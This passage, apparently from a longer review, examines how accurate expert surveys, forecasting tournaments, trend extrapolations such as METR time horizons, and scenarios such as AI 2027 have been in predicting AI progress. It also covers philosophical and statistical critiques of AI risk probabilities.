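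The 2022 panel answered the same questions six years later, with much more evidence, and did far worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than it expected, and none arrived on time or late. Some had already happened before the survey. A program had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the researchers thought AI would not play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. They also expected five milestones to take between four and ten years, but according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT met them about three months after the survey closed. The order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

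Alexander suspects that the researchers chose a number of years based on how hard a task sounded. If a fairly hard task always sounds six years away, people asked in 2016 will say 2022 and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. If AI then does it in 2023, the first group will be off by one year and the second by five, although both used the same method. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel's success was partly luck. The data partly support his explanation, since the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart.

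The error may be much larger for mathematics. The 2016 panel did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal until 2066, and the 2022 panel expected it by 2037. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) records the September 2026 announcement of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of these problems by 2040. If the solution is verified, the 2016 panel's forecast will have been forty years too late.

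### Tasks and occupations

The surveys' best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question is about when machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
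| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(Some accounts give 2059 for tasks in 2022.)

The dates for tasks and occupations contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2024 it was 56 years later. The occupation question follows a list of particular jobs, which may make people think of nurses and judges instead of machines in general. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest survey, reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

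The gap makes it hard to treat either date as what AI researchers believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers and reporting a range, which is a much fairer summary than a single year. On that basis, researchers gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The single year given as a survey's forecast is calculated from the answers, and the choice of method can change it considerably. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the survey asked half the participants when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the probability in 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each of 1,714 answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. In 2016 this method gave 2138 for occupations, but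 *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, also reports that the median respondent said 100 years, which would be 2116.

The results may also depend on who answers. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, 1,580 of them usable. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the survey's methods, and in 2023 most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. Researchers answered the 2024 survey in December of that year, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

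Still, repeating the same question shows how opinion has changed. In answers to the task question, the expected wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, which does not fit Charles Platt's joke that human-level AI is always about thirty years away. The expected date hardly changed in the first six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release.

An older survey makes the changes in expert forecasts look less like steady learning. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by somewhere between 2040 and 2050. Their definition was easier to meet because it only required machines to do most human professions about as well as a typical person. Even so, the 2024 forecast of 2042 is close to what experts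 expected before the recent advances.

### Hours in 2026 and AGI in 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about METR's time horizons. At the time, the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

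On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In less than three weeks, AI had passed the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly reached the other two forecasts.

The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's older trend. If they had used the 131-day doubling time METR had already published, they would have forecast nearly 6 hours. So the experts either did not know of the faster trend or did not expect it to last. One new model is weak evidence against their forecast, particularly because METR already had too few long tasks to measure such models well.

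The same panel was much more conservative about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. News reports often drop this condition and write "experts expect AGI in 2050". If we include the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, the probability is roughly 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

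A forecaster could consistently be surprised by Mythos in May and still say 2050, because the panel's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. METR's software tasks cover a small part of that work.

A looser definition of AGI gives a very different answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the difference between these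 answers and 2050.

Metaculus, a website that scores and combines its users' forecasts, uses a standard somewhere in between. Its best-known AGI question requires a single system to answer expert-level questions, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The median forecast was about 2031 at the start of 2025, about 2033 a year later, and October 2032 by July 2026. It moved slightly later overall, even though those 18 months included the Olympiad gold medals and the release of several much stronger models.

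Metaculus has a record that can be checked. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before, but the advantage was about 30% smaller on AI questions. This may be because AI is harder to forecast or because Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

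Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. One aim of the 2022 tournament was to find out whether they are also better at forecasting the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term dangers, including the risk that AI causes human extinction.

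Someone choosing between an optimist and a pessimist about 2100 can't decide by checking which of them did better on questions about 2024. Skill at short-range forecasting may still carry over to long-range questions, but nobody knows the right answers to those yet.

Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to AI. Assuming that little will change works well over three years, well enough to match or beat most individuals in the tournament, but it works poorly over thirty years for any technology that is improving quickly. A habit that earns high scores on short questions could therefore cause large errors on long ones. The 2.3% probability that superforecasters gave to the Olympiad gold suggests that it can cause such errors even within three years.

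In their favour, superforecasters seem to change their minds. In 2022 they were much more sceptical about AI than the experts, but on the 2026 panel they gave slightly earlier dates. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026 they also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. The 2022 and 2026 groups may contain different people, so this doesn't prove that the superforecasters who were wrong have learned from their mistakes.

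The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%, so both groups will have done very badly if he has. Otherwise, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, which would do little to show whose forecasts for 2050 deserve more trust.

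## How much confidence forecasts of advanced AI can warrant

Experts and tournament forecasters have often misjudged AI, but we can't determine from their record whether anyone could have done much better. Some critics think the errors have a more fundamental cause than a lack of skill.

### Popper's argument

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends mostly on the second claim. If someone could state today exactly what scientists will discover in 2030, we would already have the discovery. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. To explain his prediction,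 the man has to describe a wheel, and in doing so he invents it.

Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not its effects or the rate at which discoveries accumulate. Szilard could foresee what a chain reaction would do years before anyone knew which element would sustain one. Moore forecast how many components a chip would hold without knowing how engineers would fit them on. Popper partly allowed for this, writing that his argument left room for predicting that certain developments will happen under certain conditions.

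The rate of progress seems to be most predictable when progress comes from many small discoveries, none of which matters much on its own. That is why analysts can forecast the number of new drugs fairly well but not the date of an HIV vaccine. Popper's argument therefore matters more if human-level AI depends on a particular idea that nobody has had yet.

Some researchers expect larger versions of current systems, with modest improvements, to be enough for advanced AI. Others, including Yann LeCun, think that language models lack something essential, such as an internal model of how the world works. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this arguably the central disagreement in the field. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly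 much longer. Someone who agrees with him should trust trend lines less, because the trends could continue for years without leading to the missing idea.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, criticise estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a government can't use such an estimate to justify burdensome restrictions unless the forecaster can explain its basis, and they find no adequate explanation.

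Forecasters have no good base rate or suitable theory for estimating whether developers will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as base rates, but these are little help. The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate how often large ones happen, and scientists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

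Forecasters are left to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and at least a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

We might still trust forecasters who can't explain their numbers if they had been right often enough before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could show skill at forecasting very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probabilities of the events they forecast, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports every probability exactly. G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that. G's forecast for a one-in-a-million event is therefore ten thousand times too high.

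They find that F would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score with the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which uses the same penalty as a language model's training loss, F would need about a hundred million.

The required numbers of events are so large because G's mistake barely raises its Brier penalty. When an event's true probability *p* is below 0.01, G's expected penalty is only (0.01 − *p*)² higher than F's. Averaged over all events, the difference is about 0.0000003. Luck typically moves the score on a single event by about 0.2, so it takes an enormous number of events to average the luck out.

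However, this calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. In a tournament they would answer the same questions, and their scores would be identical on 99% of them, so most of the luck would cancel out. With shared questions, about a hundred thousand forecasts are needed, whichever score is used. An organiser who could somehow choose only events with a true probability below 1% would need about a thousand. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimate undetectable, although even a thousand such events would be hard to collect. A forecaster who did well on them might also forecast AI badly.

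Narayanan and Kapoor criticize forecasts of extinction from AI. They consider forecasts of AI milestones more achievable, because milestones are common enough for a forecaster to build up a record. Their main worry is that the definitions of milestones can be misleading. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

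A forecast of when machines will be able to do every job is about capability, but it has many of the same problems as a forecast of human extinction. The event can happen only once, nothing in the past closely resembles it, and we may have to wait decades to find out who was right. A good record of forecasting benchmark results a year ahead is some reason to trust a forecaster on this question, but probably not a strong one.

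### In defence of probabilities

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. She had a professional interest in forecasting, but her arguments are good. She pointed out that everyone makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they discuss policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible". People understand such words very differently, and giving numbers makes the disagreement visible.

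In one example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The worried person had given this an 80% chance, so their estimate rises only to 10.2%. The sceptic had given it a 1% chance and raises their estimate to one in a thousand.

The sceptic's numbers can't all be right. If there was a 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the risk beforehand must have been at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in a hundred thousand. Hickman describes the increase as tenfold, so she probably meant that the risk rose to one in a hundred thousand, which would be consistent. The slip helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only called the risk negligible.

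Hickman also argued that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class, and gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, although some news outlets had predicted it would not. The forecast was a success, but she chose the example knowing the result, and the question resolved within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasting can work in geopolitics.

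Her last argument, the most relevant to capability, is that we should trust people less when they call AI hype if they are repeatedly surprised by how fast it improves. This seems right for forecasts a few years ahead, but skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer ranges.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that people should state numbers but thinks that one number is not enough. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He imagines a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides we know nothing about, and asks how likely it is to land on a star.

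- One of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Only two sides definitely have no star, so up to four could have one. Lohn calls this 4/6 Plausibility.
- One of the three sides we have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from our ignorance about the unseen sides, and would vanish if we turned the die over. Lohn thinks most uncertainty about AI is of this kind. He suggests splitting every assessment into the evidence for an event, the evidence against it, and ignorance, which add up to 1. For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is the evidence for the event divided by the total evidence for and against it, or (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3.

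The same probability can reflect very different amounts of evidence. Someone who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have plenty of evidence, a quarter of it pointing towards catastrophe, or might have almost none, assigning 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 against it and 0.996 to ignorance, which also gives 25%. To tell these cases apart, Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

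An engineer who gives a 25% chance that AI will run its own research by 2030 could believe that three identified obstacles will probably prevent it, or that nobody knows whether it will happen. New measurements should change the second estimate much more easily than the first.

The method has serious weaknesses, several of which Lohn admits. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If they regard the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule. Some rules can give paradoxical results. Experts also have less practice with these numbers than with probabilities. Lohn's main aim is to communicate risk more clearly rather than to forecast more accurately.

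It would also be hard to hold anyone accountable for such a forecast. Almost no outcome could prove a forecaster wrong who reports a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, and the Brier score can't grade a range. Such a wide range may fairly describe what we know, but it makes it harder to tell which forecasters know more.

### Building a date from a trend

Forecasters often get a date for advanced AI by extending a trend until it reaches some threshold. With METR's time horizons, the calculation has three steps:

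1. Start from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.
2. Choose a threshold, such as a task that takes a person a month (167 working hours). Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.
3. Multiply by the doubling time. At 89 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024, this takes about 300 days. At 207 days, close to the long-run pace of seven months, it takes about 700.

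Doing the same for a task of 6,000 hours, or about three years' work, and repeating both calculations at 80% success gives these dates:

| Threshold | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| One-month task, 50% success | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| One-month task, 80% success | October 2027 | August 2029 |
| Three-year task, 50% success | June 2028 | March 2031 |
| Three-year task, 80% success | January 2029 | July 2032 |

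(The 80% rows start from METR's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for the same model.)

The dates span more than five years, although every calculation uses the same trend and the same model. Recent data fit the faster pace better, but the record is short, and 16 hours is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

METR's data can't show which threshold matters. A system that can finish a month-long programming project half the time would be very useful, but it might still be unable to choose a good research question or manage a team. The forecast dates also depend on the type of task. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work imply a 50% horizon of only about 2.2 hours in October 2026. From that starting point, the forecast dates for a one-month horizon become spring 2028 and spring 2030.

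The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time, which would be wrong if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the first doubling takes 207 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. AI would then reach the three-year task at 50% success in September 2029 instead of March 2031. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, because the easy improvements run out, the date becomes June 2033. We can't extend the first curve very far, because it reaches tasks of infinite length in January 2032.

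The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study that asked whether AI progress would soon speed up so much that six years' worth, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, would take only two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Nobody has good evidence about which estimate is closer to the truth.

Another way to forecast when advanced AI will arrive is to start from computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that updated versions of such models give central estimates of around 2030. They add that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has shown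 that matching it would be enough to produce advanced AI.

A very large error in the estimate of the computation required for advanced AI can shift the forecast date only modestly. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, an error of a factor of a thousand moves the date by a little over four years. If growth slowed to 50% a year, the same error would move it by 17 years. Cotra's method is therefore fairly insensitive to such errors as long as spending keeps rising quickly, but not if investment falls sharply.

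Bengio and colleagues think the growth could continue until around 2030. (They put the total increase by then at 125-fold in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another. These figures correspond to three and five years of fivefold growth.)

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes how an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and soon has systems far more capable than people.

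The scenario AI 2027 is open about its reliance on judgement. It draws on trend extrapolation, war games, feedback from experts and its authors' own experience of forecasting, and it says that it is much less well grounded after 2026. Its authors also published a model of when AI would be able to replace the best programmers, but many of the model's inputs were forecasters' estimates, such as how long it would take to get from high benchmark scores to reliable work on real software.

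Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as the date its authors expected advanced AI to arrive. The authors later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later. The difference can be large. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think advanced AI will probably arrive after 2029.

In early 2026, the authors graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. They concluded that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track. AI 2027 predicted, for example, that AI would score 85% on a well-known programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75% that August. At 65% of the original pace, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

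These forecasters deserve credit for publishing numbers that people could check and then checking them, which hardly any of the twentieth-century forecasters did. But they graded themselves, and a qualitative prediction leaves room for generous grading. They have also graded only the part of the scenario they considered best grounded.

Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's own estimate had moved from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025, and they think this difference has little practical importance. That judgment is too generous, because a government could do a lot with the extra time. In April 2025 the end of 2027 was less than three years away, so moving the date to 2030 nearly doubled the wait.

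### Two inferences from ignorance

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people should not wait for a clear sign that advanced AI is close, because there won't be one. He cited a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke poured into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In his view, a fire alarm works mainly because everyone hears it, so nobody has to fear looking foolish by leaving. He expected no equivalent for AI because people could always explain away the latest achievement.

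Yudkowsky also argued that not knowing how to build something doesn't mean it is far away, because a researcher who can't see how to do it feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He supported this with the stories about Wilbur Wright and Fermi, which are hand-picked, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

If someone rolls a twenty-sided die once a year until it lands on 1, the expected wait is always twenty years, even just before the roll that ends it. Yet the chance of a 1 within the next five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. It is therefore a mistake to take a forecast of "twenty years" as reassurance that the event won't happen soon.

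Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers, who agreed that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. One of the two who answered was confident that programs would not score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs reached that range in 2019, so the forecast seems to have held, but by less than a year. This supports Yudkowsky's more modest claim that confident forecasts about AI are rarely justified more than a year or two ahead.

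Sceptics argue that if nobody knows how to build human-level AI, nobody has good grounds for expecting it soon. If each year were one roll of a thousand-sided die, and a 1 meant success, the chance of success within five years would be only 0.5%. We can't infer the number of sides from our ignorance of how to build such an AI.

Both inferences are valid, and they don't contradict each other. People go wrong when they treat "it could be soon" as a reason to think that it will be, or "there is no proof that it's near" as a reason to think that it's far. A reader pointed out a similar mistake in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They argue that the probabilities are too unreliable to support restrictions on AI development, but also claim that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. The reader asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They also argue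 that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence about what AI will be able to do.

We also have more evidence than in 2017, when there were no measurements of how long a task AI could complete. Such measurements now show a trend that has held for several years. The trend doesn't establish the odds of success, but it makes odds as low as one in a thousand much harder to defend than they were. Yudkowsky expected forecasters to remain about as uncertain as they were until shortly before advanced AI arrived. In surveys since then, researchers have moved their dates much earlier, although the disagreement he predicted has continued. His view is hard to test further because he could explain continued calm as people ignoring the warning signs, and widespread alarm as a sign that advanced AI is near.

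### A range for 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, gives no date for human-level AI. It presents four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed with the report's writers:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need a lot of help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
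| Progress slows | Useful assistants that still struggle to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. This is probably a fair account of expert opinion, and governments can use it for planning. But a range from a standstill to human-level AI is very unlikely to be wrong, so without probabilities nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether it was a good forecast.

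One of the report's projections was specific enough to check. If the length of task that AI can complete at 80% success kept doubling every seven months, AI would be able to complete software projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028 and days by 2030. Bengio and colleagues presented this as an extrapolation of the trend, not a prediction. METR published its figure of just over three hours in May 2026, three months after the report appeared.

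### Gaps in the methods

Sarma and colleagues rate how robust the main kinds of evidence are. They give high ratings to investment, the growth of computing power, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates, a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, and a low rating to forecasts of a particular year. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts AI.

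The high rating given to the shift in forecasts seems too generous. Surveys, prediction websites and computing models have all moved to earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues treat them as largely independent methods that support each other. But the people behind all three saw the same new AI systems and read much of the same commentary. If one group is overreacting to ChatGPT and its successors, the others probably are too.

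The review identifies several gaps that are easier to fix. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the most influential models, including Cotra's. They should, because an outside team found the fitting error in the Chinchilla scaling law only by redoing the calculation. Some benchmarks also depend on the companies whose models they test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until OpenAI announced its own model's score.

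Sarma and colleagues asked AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of their text, then checked the claims and references themselves. They missed at least one mistake, repeating Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts years after Katja Grace found the spreadsheet error behind it. Human reviewers make such mistakes too, but this one shows how long a wrong result can keep being repeated in a field where few people check each other's work.

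They recommend more forecasts of intermediate milestones, which would give forecasters a track record within a few years, and tests that AI companies do not control. They would also like companies to measure how much of their AI research is automated, which would help show whether progress is about to speed up. Much of this would take years to set up, and they acknowledge that if the shortest credible timelines are right, many of the improvements will come too late to help.
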